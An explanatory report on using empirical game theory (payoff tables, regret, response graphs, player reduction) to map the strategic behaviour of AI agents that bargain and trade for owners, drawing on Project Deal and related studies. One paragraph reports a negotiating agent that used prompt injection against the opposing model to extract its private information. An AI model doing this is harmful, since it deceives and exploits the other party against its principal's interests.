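# Mapping strategic behaviour among deployed AI agents with empirical games and response graphs

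## Games, payoff tables and response graphs

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying strategic situations that are too complicated to write down as equations. An analyst runs agents against one another, records what each of them earns, and enters the averages in a table. The analyst can then study that table as they would a textbook game, using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Computer scientists developed the method around 2000 for auctions and simulated markets, and others have since used it on poker, cyber-security and programs that play Go and StarCraft.

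AI agents built on language models are a newer subject for game-theoretic analysis. They have begun to bargain, set prices and trade for different owners, and how well each agent does depends on which others it meets. Mapping their behaviour therefore means working out what each agent would do given the others.

Some of the data needed for empirical games already exists. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) gave 69 of the AI company's employees $100 each and an agent running on a Claude model. For a week in December 2025, the agents bought and sold their owners' belongings without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals were honoured, and three parallel markets ran for comparison. In two of the four markets, about half the owners got Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, and those owners did worse. For the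 same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, on a median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

In *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The model again made more difference than the instructions. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times, agents told to be tough and unsparing still came out slightly ahead, while some of the more cooperative ones knowingly accepted books lower on their owners' lists so that everyone would get one.

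The result describes tough agents in a market that also held accommodating ones, so it doesn't show that every owner should make their agent tough. If they all did, the accommodating agents would disappear, and perhaps the advantage would too. To predict what would happen then, one needs to know what each kind of agent earns against each other kind, not just an average over whoever happened to be in the market. The question will probably become more pressing, since Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that dealings between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes them go well.

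### Strategies, payoffs and regret

A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation that could come up. A negotiator that opens high and gives way at the third counter-offer is following one strategy. With AI agents, a strategy is in practice the whole agent, meaning a model with its prompt, tools and settings, so the same model with a politer prompt counts as another strategy. A meta-game is a game in which each player's move is the choice of which agent to use. A profile is one choice of strategy for every player. A player's payoff is what that player earns on average in a profile, and the payoff table lists these averages. In an empirical game, the averages come from runs or records rather than being written down in advance.

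In an invented example, two owners each choose a Tough, Fair or Soft negotiator to settle a deal. The table gives the payoff to the owner making the choice, and the same table applies to both owners.

| Own strategy | Against Tough | Against Fair | Against Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Fair | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Soft | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The best response to an opponent is the strategy with the highest payoff in that opponent's column. Soft is the best response to Tough, earning 2 where the other strategies earn 1 and 0. Fair is the best response to Fair, and Tough is the best response to Soft. A ranking by average score would hide this, because Fair has the highest average across the three opponents (3, compared with about 2.67 for each of the others) but is the best response only to itself.

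A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Fair with Fair qualifies, because either owner would drop from 4 to 3 or 2 by switching. So does Tough with Soft, whichever owner has the Tough agent. An owner whose Soft agent faces a Tough one earns 2 and would prefer the 4 from Fair with Fair, but both owners would have to switch to get there. Switching to Fair alone would earn that owner only 1. The two payoffs add up to 8 in all three equilibria, which differ only in how that total is split.

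Players can also use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over strategies. A mixed strategy can describe one player who randomises or a population in which a given share of the members uses each strategy. A strategy's payoff is then its average against the opponents a player might meet. In a population that is half Tough and half Soft, a Tough negotiator earns 3 on average (half of 0 plus half of 6), while Fair and Soft earn 2.5 each. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The negotiation game has mixed equilibria in addition to its three pure ones.

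Most profiles fall short of equilibrium, some by a little and some by a lot. Regret measures the shortfall as the most a player could gain by changing strategy alone. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the method, write it for player i at a profile σ as

εᵢ(σ) = [ max over s′ in Sᵢ of uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) ] − uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the set of strategies open to player i, uᵢ is that player's payoff, σᵢ is the player's current strategy and σ₋ᵢ is what everyone else plays. The regret of a profile is the largest regret of any player in it. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. A profile whose regret is at most a small number ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. If both owners send Soft, each earns 3 but could have earned 6 by sending Tough, so the regret is 3. If both mix Tough and Soft half and half, each earns 2.75 but could earn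 3 by always sending Tough, so the regret is only 0.25 and the profile is close to stable.

In *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013) use regret to measure a profile's stability, and so as one indication of whether rational agents might choose it. They treat equilibrium as a starting point, warn that its predictions need not be very accurate, and want behavioural evidence used wherever it exists. Their warning is quite relevant to language models. The cooperative book traders deliberately made concessions to benefit other participants, which one would not expect from a table of their owners' winnings alone.

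### The response graph

The same table can also be drawn as a graph. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) defines a graph whose points are the profiles of a game. An arrow connects two profiles if they differ in only one player's strategy, and it points to the profile that gives that player the higher payoff. If the payoffs are equal, arrows run in both directions. Other writers call this the better-response graph or, as in the rest of this report, the response graph.

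The nine profiles of the negotiation game can be arranged in a three-by-three square, where the first owner's choice sets the row and the second owner's choice sets the column. Arrows run only along rows and columns, because a diagonal step would need both owners to change at once. Each row and each column has three profiles and therefore three arrows, one between each pair, which makes eighteen in all.

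| Profile | Payoffs | Arrows lead to | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough–Tough | 0, 0 | Fair–Tough, Soft–Tough, Tough–Fair, Tough–Soft | 2 |
| Soft–Soft | 3, 3 | Fair–Soft, Tough–Soft, Soft–Fair, Soft–Tough | 3 |
| Tough–Fair | 2, 1 | Fair–Fair, Soft–Fair, Tough–Soft | 2 |
| Fair–Tough | 1, 2 | Fair–Fair, Fair–Soft, Soft–Tough | 2 |
| Fair–Soft | 4, 3 | Tough–Soft, Fair–Fair | 2 |
| Soft–Fair | 3, 4 | Soft–Tough, Fair–Fair | 2 |
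| Fair–Fair | 4, 4 | none | 0 |
| Tough–Soft | 6, 2 | none | 0 |
| Soft–Tough | 2, 6 | none | 0 |

Tough–Tough and Soft–Soft have arrows going out but none coming in, so two owners who start there have reason to move and no reason to come back. Four profiles have arrows both in and out. The remaining three have arrows coming in but none going out, which makes them sinks, and as Biggar and Shames point out, the sinks of the graph are exactly the pure Nash equilibria. In this game, any chain of profitable changes reaches one of them within three steps, but the same starting profile can lead to different equilibria. From Tough–Tough, a single change by either owner can end at the equilibrium that favours the other, and two changes, one by each, can end at Fair–Fair. α-Rank is one attempt to identify which profiles matter most in the long run. It ranks them by how much time a random walk on the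 graph spends at each.

Some games have no sink. In Matching Pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to mismatch, the four arrows run in a circle, so there is no pure equilibrium. A sink component generalises the sink to a set of profiles that can all reach one another along arrows and that no arrow leaves. A pure equilibrium with no ties is a sink component with one member, and the four profiles in Matching Pennies together form a sink component.

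Two similar graphs are easy to confuse with the response graph. A deviation graph, which Wellman and colleagues describe in their survey, keeps only the most profitable change from each profile. From Tough–Fair, it would show the first owner's move to Fair, which gains 2, and omit the two moves that gain 1. A best-response graph between strategies is smaller still. Its points are the three negotiators, with an arrow from each to the best reply to it: Tough points to Soft, Soft points to Tough, and Fair points to itself. The loop between Tough and Soft corresponds to two stable pairings in the full response graph, although it could be mistaken for endless cycling. The full response graph has no cycles.

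The plain response graph also omits the size of each payoff gain. An arrow for a gain of 1 looks the same as an arrow for a gain of 3 unless the analyst labels them.

### Building the table, and where the practice comes from

In an empirical game, the analyst estimates the payoffs from simulation instead of making them up, as in the invented game. The analyst picks a few strategies, runs each profile many times in a simulator, and uses the average payoffs as estimates. Solving the resulting table gives one or more candidate equilibria of the restricted game, which is the game limited to the strategies included so far. The analyst then searches outside that set for a strategy that would do better against a candidate. If the search finds one, the analyst adds it to the table, simulates the new profiles, and solves again. Wellman and colleagues used this loop in 2013 to study whether the machines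 on a computer network would choose to obey a security protocol. They alternated between searching for rule-breaking strategies that would do better against the most obedient equilibrium and rule-abiding ones that would do better against the least obedient. Their procedure stops when no candidate remains to be checked or, as they say is usual, when time runs out. They found evidence of substantial but not universal compliance, enough to meet the protocol's security goals.

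The survey by Wellman and colleagues traces games over a deliberately limited set of strategies to Armantier and co-authors in 2000, and the first published game estimated by simulation to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation. Walsh studied how supply chains form when firms bid in an auction for combinations of goods. He simulated combinations of bidding rules and looked for approximate equilibria among them. A 2002 paper by Walsh and colleagues at IBM, on pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, was the first to argue openly for analysing simulated games in this way. A group at the University of Michigan then named the method and developed it over two decades, doing much of that work on the Trading Agent Competition, a series of simulated markets to which research groups sent their own trading programs. One of the group's studies helped explain why the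 2003 supply-chain tournament fell into bouts of ruinous price cutting. Kiekintveld's 2008 Michigan dissertation, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, reports a successful application to the same supply-chain game, where game theory had until then played almost no part. These competitions are probably the closest precedent for deployed AI agents, since separate teams with different ideas wrote the programs and someone had to work out afterwards how they interacted.

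### Three gaps between the table and the world

Wellman and colleagues insist that an empirical game is a model, and they list the ways it differs from the situation it represents. The simulator may only approximate that situation, the table covers only some of the possible strategies, and the payoffs are estimated from noisy or sparse data. Each problem needs a different remedy, and more simulation runs improve only the payoff estimates.

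**The simulator is itself a model.** An analyst studying human traders has to simulate them, but an analyst with access to a deployed AI agent can often run the agent itself. The error then comes mostly from how the simulator represents the agent's surroundings: the stakes, the counterparties, and what the agent knows about its owner. Anthropic's volunteers were colleagues swapping possessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial. In the book trial, an agent given a five-minute chat ordered pairs of books as its owner would 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mainly to such missing information and less to poor trading. A simulator that gave every agent its owner's true preferences would produce clean payoffs, but they would not describe a real market. The payoff table also reduces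 a long exchange of offers to one choice of agent at the start, so it leaves out owners who would change the prompt halfway through, unless the analyst adds that habit as a separate strategy.

Leaving strategies out of a game can hide equilibria or produce false ones. Without Soft, the negotiation game has only Tough and Fair. Fair earns more than Tough against either opponent, so the only equilibrium is Fair with Fair, and Tough looks like a mistake. Adding Soft creates two more equilibria, both of which include Tough. The loop of solving and searching could miss them. A search for a strategy that beats Fair with Fair would try Soft, find that it earns 3 where Fair earns 4, and stop. Fair with Fair is still an equilibrium of the larger game, but the analyst would never learn of the other two. In other cases, adding a strategy rules out the candidate equilibrium, because a profile with low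 regret among a few strategies can have high regret once others are available.

It is hard to list all the strategies of real agents, because they come up with moves that nobody anticipated. 凤凰网 reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as employment contracts and leases. In one of them, an agent tried to extract the other side's private information by prompt injection, planting text meant to act as an instruction to the opposing model. A payoff table built to compare tough negotiators with fair ones would have had no row for this strategy.

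**Payoffs are noisy.** A single pair of runs can be badly misleading. In Project Deal, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35. Those two sales alone would suggest that the stronger model has a $30 advantage, more than ten times the $2.68 that Anthropic estimated across all items that sold at least twice. Such errors matter most when they reverse an arrow. Fair with Fair is an equilibrium of the negotiation game because Fair earns 4 against Fair, while Soft earns 3. If the runs happened to give 3.4 for Fair and 3.6 for Soft, the arrow between Fair–Fair and Soft–Fair would reverse, and the map would no longer show the fair equilibrium even though the negotiators had not changed.

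Even with large samples, the number of equilibria can depend on a very small payoff difference. For a small auction with three bidders, Wellman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each distinct profile. Each bidder offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of what the next item would add to the value of the goods already won. The resulting table has one pure equilibrium, in which everyone uses 0.3. When everyone uses 0.5, each bidder earns 36.8, and a bidder who switches to 0.3 while the others stay at 0.5 earns 36.9. Without that gain of 0.1, the profile where everyone uses 0.5 would also be an equilibrium. The difference matters little to an analyst who accepts approximate equilibria and would count both profiles, but a unique prediction would depend on it.

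Because of these gaps, the regret an analyst calculates from an estimated table differs from the regret an owner would face in the world. Researchers can measure the difference when they have the true game. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a two-player bargaining game in which algorithms learn from a fixed set of recorded play, too small to cover the full range of strategies, and scores their solutions by regret in the true game. Nobody has the true game for agents that trade on behalf of real owners, so researchers cannot run the same check on them.

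## Deciding who the players are and what counts as a payoff

Before running anything, an analyst has to decide whose choices the table describes, what they choose between and what they are trying to get. These decisions went unexplained in the negotiation game, where the players were owners, the strategies were three ready-made negotiators, and the payoffs were the owners' earnings. With real agents, an analyst could decide differently, and the same set of deals can then produce different arrows in the response graph.

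### Owners, developers and running copies

Each arrow in the response graph stands for a change that one player makes alone, so a player should be able to make that change. With AI agents, the candidates are the owner who picks an agent, the developer who trains its model, and each running copy of that model.

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) treats owners as the players. Two parties, Alice and Bob, each pick a language model to bargain for them, and each cell of the payoff table gives the expected payoffs for one pair of models. Such a table shows whether an owner should switch models, if owners can choose. Owners in Project Deal couldn't, because Anthropic assigned the models and kept that part of the experiment secret. An arrow from Haiku to Opus would represent a switch that those owners might have wanted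 but could not make.

A developer's move, such as retraining a model, changes many agents at once. Treating developers as players shows what happens when all the copies of a model change together, but it hides which customers gain and which lose. Treating each running copy as a player suits questions about moves inside a conversation, such as whether to reveal a deadline. But copies with the same prompt and information behave much alike, so it's doubtful that one could change strategy while the rest didn't. A copy also has no earnings of its own, so the analyst has to use its owner's as the payoff.

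Buyers and sellers usually need separate payoffs. The negotiation game could use one payoff table for both owners because they were interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues call a game role-symmetric if players are interchangeable within each role, such as buyer or seller, but not necessarily across roles.

### How much of the agent belongs to the strategy

Shapira and colleagues count the model alone as the strategy, which gives them 13 strategies and 169 ordered pairs for each set of market rules. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held the model fixed and varied the prompt. They recruited 253 people to write instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had every agent negotiate with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Their data can show which instructions do well against which, but not whether the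 same instructions would help a different model. Varying both the model and the prompt would require many more games, since 13 models with 200 prompts each would make 2,600 strategies and 6.76 million ordered pairs.

The evidence conflicts on whether the prompt matters enough to justify that. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the model made far more difference than the instructions. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. The writers' gender and personality helped to predict the results, even though the agents had no access to either. Anthropic acknowledges the conflict. The findings may differ partly because Anthropic tested one feature of the instructions, their aggressiveness, while the other experiment compared everything one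 person wrote with everything another wrote.

An analyst can safely merge prompts into one row only if their payoffs against the same opponents are similar. Otherwise, a row labelled "Opus" shows an average over whatever prompts its owners wrote, and that average will shift when they write new ones.

Memory raises a similar problem. An agent that remembers a broken promise may treat the same counterparty differently next time, so its payoff depends on its history. The analyst can wipe memory before each run, which makes runs comparable but removes reputation, or treat memory as part of the strategy and run whole sequences of deals. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) also adds a simulated user who takes part throughout a negotiation, and this changes both the deals agents reach and how they negotiate. Project Deal's agents worked without supervision, so their results may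 not carry over to agents whose owners step in.

### What to count as a payoff

The obvious payoff is the owner's gain, but it can't be calculated from prices alone. A seller who gets $65 for a bicycle gains $65 minus whatever the bicycle was worth to them. Anthropic interviewed its volunteers about the prices they wanted, which makes a rough estimate possible. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had, a mistake that couldn't be detected from the price.

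There is good evidence for an arrow from Haiku to Opus if the payoff is money, but the data are too weak to draw one if the payoff is owners' satisfaction. Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users and got better prices, but they rated their deals only about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

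How the analyst scores failed negotiations can alone reverse an arrow in the response graph. Vaccaro and colleagues found that agents with warm, friendly prompts earned more in negotiations that covered several issues, such as those over leases and job offers, because they reached agreement more often. Among completed deals, they earned less. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and gains 4 each time, while a tough one closes half and gains 6. If failures count as zero, the warm agent averages 3.6 and the tough one 3. If the analyst drops the failures, the averages become 4 and 6, so the tough agent does better.

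A payoff of zero for no deal is an assumption about what the owner gets without one. *Diagon* (2026) simulates a labour market in which agents can pay each other to do tasks. It measures the no-deal payoff directly by also having each agent complete its own tasks.

A developer's revenue can diverge from the owner's gain. If a developer charges by the amount of text its model processes, it earns more from a long negotiation than from a short one with the same result, so using revenue as the payoff could favour slow haggling that does nothing for owners. Task scores are easier to collect, but they can leave out the conflict between the players. A score for total value created would rate all three equilibria of the negotiation game equally and hide how unevenly two of them split the total. Scoring one deal at a time can also miss conflicts between deals. Two negotiations can each look reasonable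 and still promise the same item to different buyers, so *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated consumer market, tracks who owns each item and who has promised it.

### A few models behind many players

Treating owners as players assumes that they decide separately, but if thousands of them rely on the same model, their decisions share a source. The theoretical paper *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case by making the advice providers the players.

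One approach starts with an ordinary game that has several roles, such as buyer and seller. A very large population plays it in many separate encounters at once. Each member of the population is a client of one provider and follows that provider's instructions. Clients meet at random, and none of them knows who advises the others. A provider's strategy is the full set of instructions it gives, and its payoff is the total its clients earn.

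If every provider advises clients in only one role, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game with independent players. A provider that advises only buyers, for example, never has clients on both sides of a deal, so it can do no better than give each buyer the best advice for that buyer. The number of providers advising buyers therefore doesn't affect the possible outcomes. New outcomes can appear only when a provider advises more than one role, because its clients may then meet each other.

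Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The payoffs are losses:

| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −2 | −5 |
| Defect | 0 | −4 |

Independent players both defect and get −4 each. If one provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and a second advises the rest, there is only one equilibrium: the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so they average 0.9 × −2 + 0.1 × −5 = −2.3. They would average −4 if it told them all to defect, and −2.7 if it told one role to cooperate and the other to defect. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators, so they average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1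 × −4 = −0.4.

Whether this outcome counts as stable depends on who the players are. A single client of the large provider who ignored the advice and defected would get −0.4 instead of −2.3. The outcome has a regret of 1.9 if the clients are the players, so arrows lead away from it, but its regret is zero if the providers are the players. One provider was mostly playing against itself, but an analyst who saw widespread cooperation and had only the clients' table might conclude that the agents were irrational or unusually kind.

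No single correction for a provider's size works in every game. The large provider's clients do worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a game where three roles share a prize for picking the majority option, the larger of two providers always does better. Shaki and colleagues construct a game with ten roles in which only groups of exactly four can win. A provider that advises four roles earns its clients an average of 12.25 each, compared with 9.998 for one that advises five roles and nothing for one that advises a single role. An analyst therefore needs to know both the game and each provider's share of each role.

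Repeated encounters allow many more outcomes. Shaki and colleagues prove that if providers care enough about the future, they can approximately sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the payoff the others could force it down to. Providers see what their clients' opponents did but not who advised them, so it is hard to tell who broke an agreement. If 1% too many clients in one role depart from the agreed pattern, any provider with clients in that role could be responsible. To get around this, the proof has the providers take turns making test moves at random times. If the total departure ever exceeds what the provider under test could have caused alone, that provider is cleared of blame. A table of single encounters would miss this kind of cooperation unless its strategies included responses to past behaviour.

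Shaki and colleagues describe a possible future and make no claim about current deployments. They assume that clients obey their provider and never switch, and that providers care about their clients' total earnings. Developers today typically optimise models to be useful to each user individually. If no provider pursues the clients' total earnings, a shared model may still make its users behave alike, but nobody chooses that behaviour for its effect on the group. In that case, keeping owners as the players and noting which model each one uses is reasonable. Project Deal would be a borderline case, since every buyer and seller had a Claude agent.

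### Logs and controlled runs

Once the players, strategies and payoffs are defined, the data can come from logs of deployed agents or from controlled runs. Logs come from agents with real owners and real stakes, and simulated agents may not behave as deployed ones do. But Shapira and colleagues point out that such logs are not publicly available at scale. Companies would often keep the logs confidential, and the logs also raise privacy problems and rarely include what a deal was worth to each side. The researchers instead used GLEE, a benchmark of about 80,000 simulated games between language models.

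Even complete logs are not enough to identify an equilibrium, because they cover only the pairings that occurred, and an equilibrium also depends on what would have happened in others. Suppose all the owners in the negotiation game have settled on Fair. Their logs contain thousands of deals, all worth 4 to each side. Fair with Fair is an equilibrium because an owner who switched to Tough or Soft would get a lower payoff, but the logs don't include those lower payoffs.

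Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, prove that this gap can make it impossible to identify an equilibrium reliably. They construct two three-by-three games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The games have different equilibria, but the payoffs in the two equilibrium cells are the same in both games. A log of only those two cells fits either game, and whatever strategies an analyst recommends, the players' regrets add up to at least 1 in one of the games, where payoffs run from −1 to 1. To confirm an equilibrium, the analyst needs data on its entire row and column, five of the nine cells, because these contain every change that one player could make alone. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, likewise show that data on such one-player changes are necessary. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in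 General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) points out that this requirement is circular, because one must already know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are sufficient to find it. In controlled runs, however, the analyst can collect data on the missing pairings.

### When logs reverse an arrow

Logs can also be misleading about agents that appear in them often. In this invented example, owners use agent X or agent Y against the same kind of counterparty, and some deals are easier than others.

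| Agent | Gain on an easy deal | Gain on a hard deal | Share of its deals that are easy | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 80% | 3.4 |
| Y | 5 | 2 | 20% | 2.6 |

Suppose agent X earns 4 on easy deals and 1 on hard ones, while agent Y earns 5 and 2. Y earns 1 more on both kinds of deal, so the arrow should run from X to Y. But if 80% of X's logged deals are easy and only 20% of Y's are, X averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 and Y averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, so an arrow based on these averages runs from Y to X. Owners could cause this by saving their best agent for their hardest deals, and a longer log would only estimate the same misleading averages more precisely.

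Similarly, in Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. When Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant.

**Random matching** removes this problem by letting chance decide which agent handles which deal, so X and Y face the same mix on average. If half the deals were easy, X would average 2.5 and Y 3.5. This requires someone with the power to assign agents, and the usual analysis assumes that one owner's agent doesn't affect another owner's results. That assumption often fails in markets, because participants compete. If Y takes the best offers, it leaves worse ones for X, and the measured difference between them overstates what all the owners would gain by moving to Y together. According to *Interference,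 Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), the resulting error can be as large as the effect the experiment is meant to measure. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) proposes a new estimate for experiments that randomise buyers and sellers at the same time. For small effects, the existing estimate is too high and the new one is too low.

Competition mainly limits which arrow in a response graph an experiment supports. An experiment that gives X to half the owners and Y to the other half measures what one owner would gain by switching in an evenly split market. The gain could be quite different in a market where everyone else uses X.

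**Stratifying** means comparing X with Y separately on easy and hard deals, then averaging each agent's results over the same mix of deals. Here Y is ahead by 1 whatever the mix. If X were better on easy deals and Y on hard ones, the direction of the arrow would depend on the mix. Stratifying works on existing logs, but it assumes that the logs include everything that affected both the choice of agent and the gain, and that each agent handled some deals of each kind.

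It also assumes that a deal was easy or hard before the agent got involved. If X met more easy deals because it was better at finding them, its 80% share partly reflects skill, and stratifying would remove a real advantage. Anthropic raises a related concern that its own price estimates may overstate the effect of Opus if Opus agents sought out better opportunities. Stratifying makes sense if the strategy in the table covers only negotiating deals, but not if it also includes finding them.

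**Reweighting** keeps the log but gives more weight to the kinds of deal that an agent met too rarely. To imitate a market where half the deals are easy, each of X's easy deals counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each of its hard deals 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. X's average falls to 2.5, and the opposite weights raise Y's to 3.5. The method needs the probability with which each agent met each kind of deal. Rare records get large weights, which makes the estimate noisy, and no weight can recover a pairing that never occurred. *Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) gives an example of two games that produce identical logs because one player never tries one of its two actions. Switching to that action would yield 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other, and no test based on the logs can distinguish the games better than chance. The paper's method, which chooses between models of the payoffs,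 gives no answer when the logs lack a combination it needs.

### What records of agent markets supply

Project Deal is probably the closest thing to a usable record of real agent-to-agent trade. It has known owners, a known model for each, random assignment in two of its four markets, and 782 completed deals. Anthropic reports an average price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. These averages are prices rather than gains, and they cover different goods, so they can't be used directly as entries in a payoff table. Anthropic's same-item comparisons use 161 items that sold at least twice. No market used only Haiku, so the data can't show what the first owner to switch to Opus would gain.

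The largest public record covers payments and contains no bargaining. x402 is a protocol that lets software, including AI agents, pay for data or computing online, and each payment leaves an entry on a public blockchain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on one network in the 280 days to June 2026. It classified 21.20% as fictitious, because the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 63.78% as internal to a cluster of linked wallets. The remaining 15.02% may have been trade between independent parties.

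Even the number of payments depends on how researchers identify them. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 11.64 million on the same network, worth $639,049, using a shorter list of the intermediaries that relay them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that on the blockchain an x402 payment looks the same as any other transfer of the same authorised type. The blockchain also doesn't show who controls a payment, so an analyst can't reliably identify the players. Blockchain records include the price of a purchase, but not the model, the prompt or its value to the buyer, and they omit purchases that fell through.

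Simulated markets fill many of these gaps. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source market of customer and business agents with measurable business results. *BazaarBench* adds repeated trades with records of each item's condition and ownership, and *Diagon* varies the model family, the market rules and whether agents have honest, adversarial or collaborative prompts. In these simulations, the analyst knows every strategy and can run any pairing. However, a single run of a mixed market gives only one average payoff per kind of agent in that particular population, so filling a payoff table requires rerunning the market with different populations.

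To build a payoff table from its own logs, a company would need to record every negotiation, including those that failed. Along with any agreed price, each record would need the agent's owner, exact model version, prompt and tools, what each side would have accepted, and the probability of that agent meeting that counterparty.

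## Choosing which combinations of agents to run

Rerunning a market with different populations soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows so fast. If n players each choose among m strategies, there are mⁿ profiles. Two owners choosing among five agents have 25, ten owners have almost ten million, and a hundred owners have about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Analysing a finished payoff table is quick compared with filling it. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) proves that a computer can find all the sink components of a game in time nearly proportional to the size of its table. Because filling the table is the slow part, the analyst has to decide which profiles to run and how to do without the rest.

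### Interchangeable agents

The number of profiles falls sharply if it doesn't matter which owner uses which agent. Wellman and colleagues call a game symmetric if all players have the same strategies and payoff function, and if a player's payoff depends only on its own strategy and how many of the others use each strategy. A profile is then a list of counts, such as six Tough negotiators, three Fair and one Soft. *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction* (Wiedenbeck and Wellman, 2012) counts the possible lists by representing the n players as dots in a row, with m − 1 bars dividing them into groups by which of the m strategies they use. Each arrangement of dots and bars is one profile, and there are C(n + m − 1, n) ways to choose which of the n + m − 1 symbols are dots.

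| Players | Strategies | Profiles if all players are distinct | Profiles if players are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | 5 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 15 | 15 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | 77,558,760 |
| 100 | 5 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4,598,126 |

Even with symmetry, there are often too many profiles to run. At one second per profile, the game with 15 players and 15 strategies would take more than two years, and a negotiation between language models usually lasts longer than a second. Noisy payoffs also make it necessary to run each profile repeatedly. Each new strategy adds more profiles than the last. For example, twenty traders with three strategies have 231 profiles, and a fourth strategy adds another 1,540.

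In a role-symmetric game, such as one between buyers and sellers, the analyst counts the profiles within each role and multiplies the counts. Ten buyers and ten sellers, each choosing between two strategies, have 11 × 11 = 121 profiles. With five strategies each, they have 1,001 × 1,001, or just over a million.

Deployed agents often can't be treated as interchangeable, because moving first can be enough to change how well an agent does. In the bargaining games of *GLEE* (2024), people did considerably worse than language models as Bob, who receives the first offer, but significantly better than the models as Alice, who makes it. Averaging over the two roles would hide this difference. *When Agents Lie* (2026) placed one model among a majority of another in multiplayer games, including El Farol, in which going to a bar pays off only if it isn't too crowded. In that game, a Claude agent among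 GPT agents averaged 4.35 in the first position and 0.90 in the fifth. Unless that gap is noise, knowing how many agents of each kind are playing is not enough to predict what they earn.

Assigning positions at random restores symmetry on average, but it misrepresents a market where owners can choose their position. Players who differ in lasting ways need separate roles. A retailer with thousands of purchasing agents has different payoffs from someone selling one bicycle, and Shaki and colleagues showed with their Prisoner's Dilemma that providers with unequal market shares aren't interchangeable. Each added role makes the table larger, and if every player has their own role, the number of combinations is back at mⁿ.

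### Letting four players stand for a hundred

Player reduction replaces a large game with a small one whose payoffs come from runs of the large one. An early version, Wellman and co-authors' hierarchical reduction, treats each player in the small game as a group of agents that switch strategies together. With four players and a hundred agents, each player controls 25. But whether an outcome is an equilibrium depends on what one agent would gain by switching alone, and this version only gives payoffs for 25 agents switching at once.

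Wiedenbeck and Wellman give the example of agents that pay to create links in a shared network. A single agent might gain by dropping its links, because the network would survive without them. If a whole bloc dropped its links, the network could collapse and the bloc would lose. The small game could therefore have an equilibrium that the large game lacks.

Their own method, deviation-preserving reduction, keeps the effect of a single switch. Each player in the small game controls one agent, and the other players stand for everyone else. With 100 agents, a four-player small game and strategies A to E, it works as follows:

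1. Pick a strategy for the single agent, say A.
2. Pick strategies for the other three players, say A, B and C.
3. Scale those three up to the remaining 99 agents, 33 each. With the single agent, this makes 34 A, 33 B and 33 C.
4. Run that full-size profile and record what an A agent earns. This is A's payoff in the small profile with two As, one B and one C.
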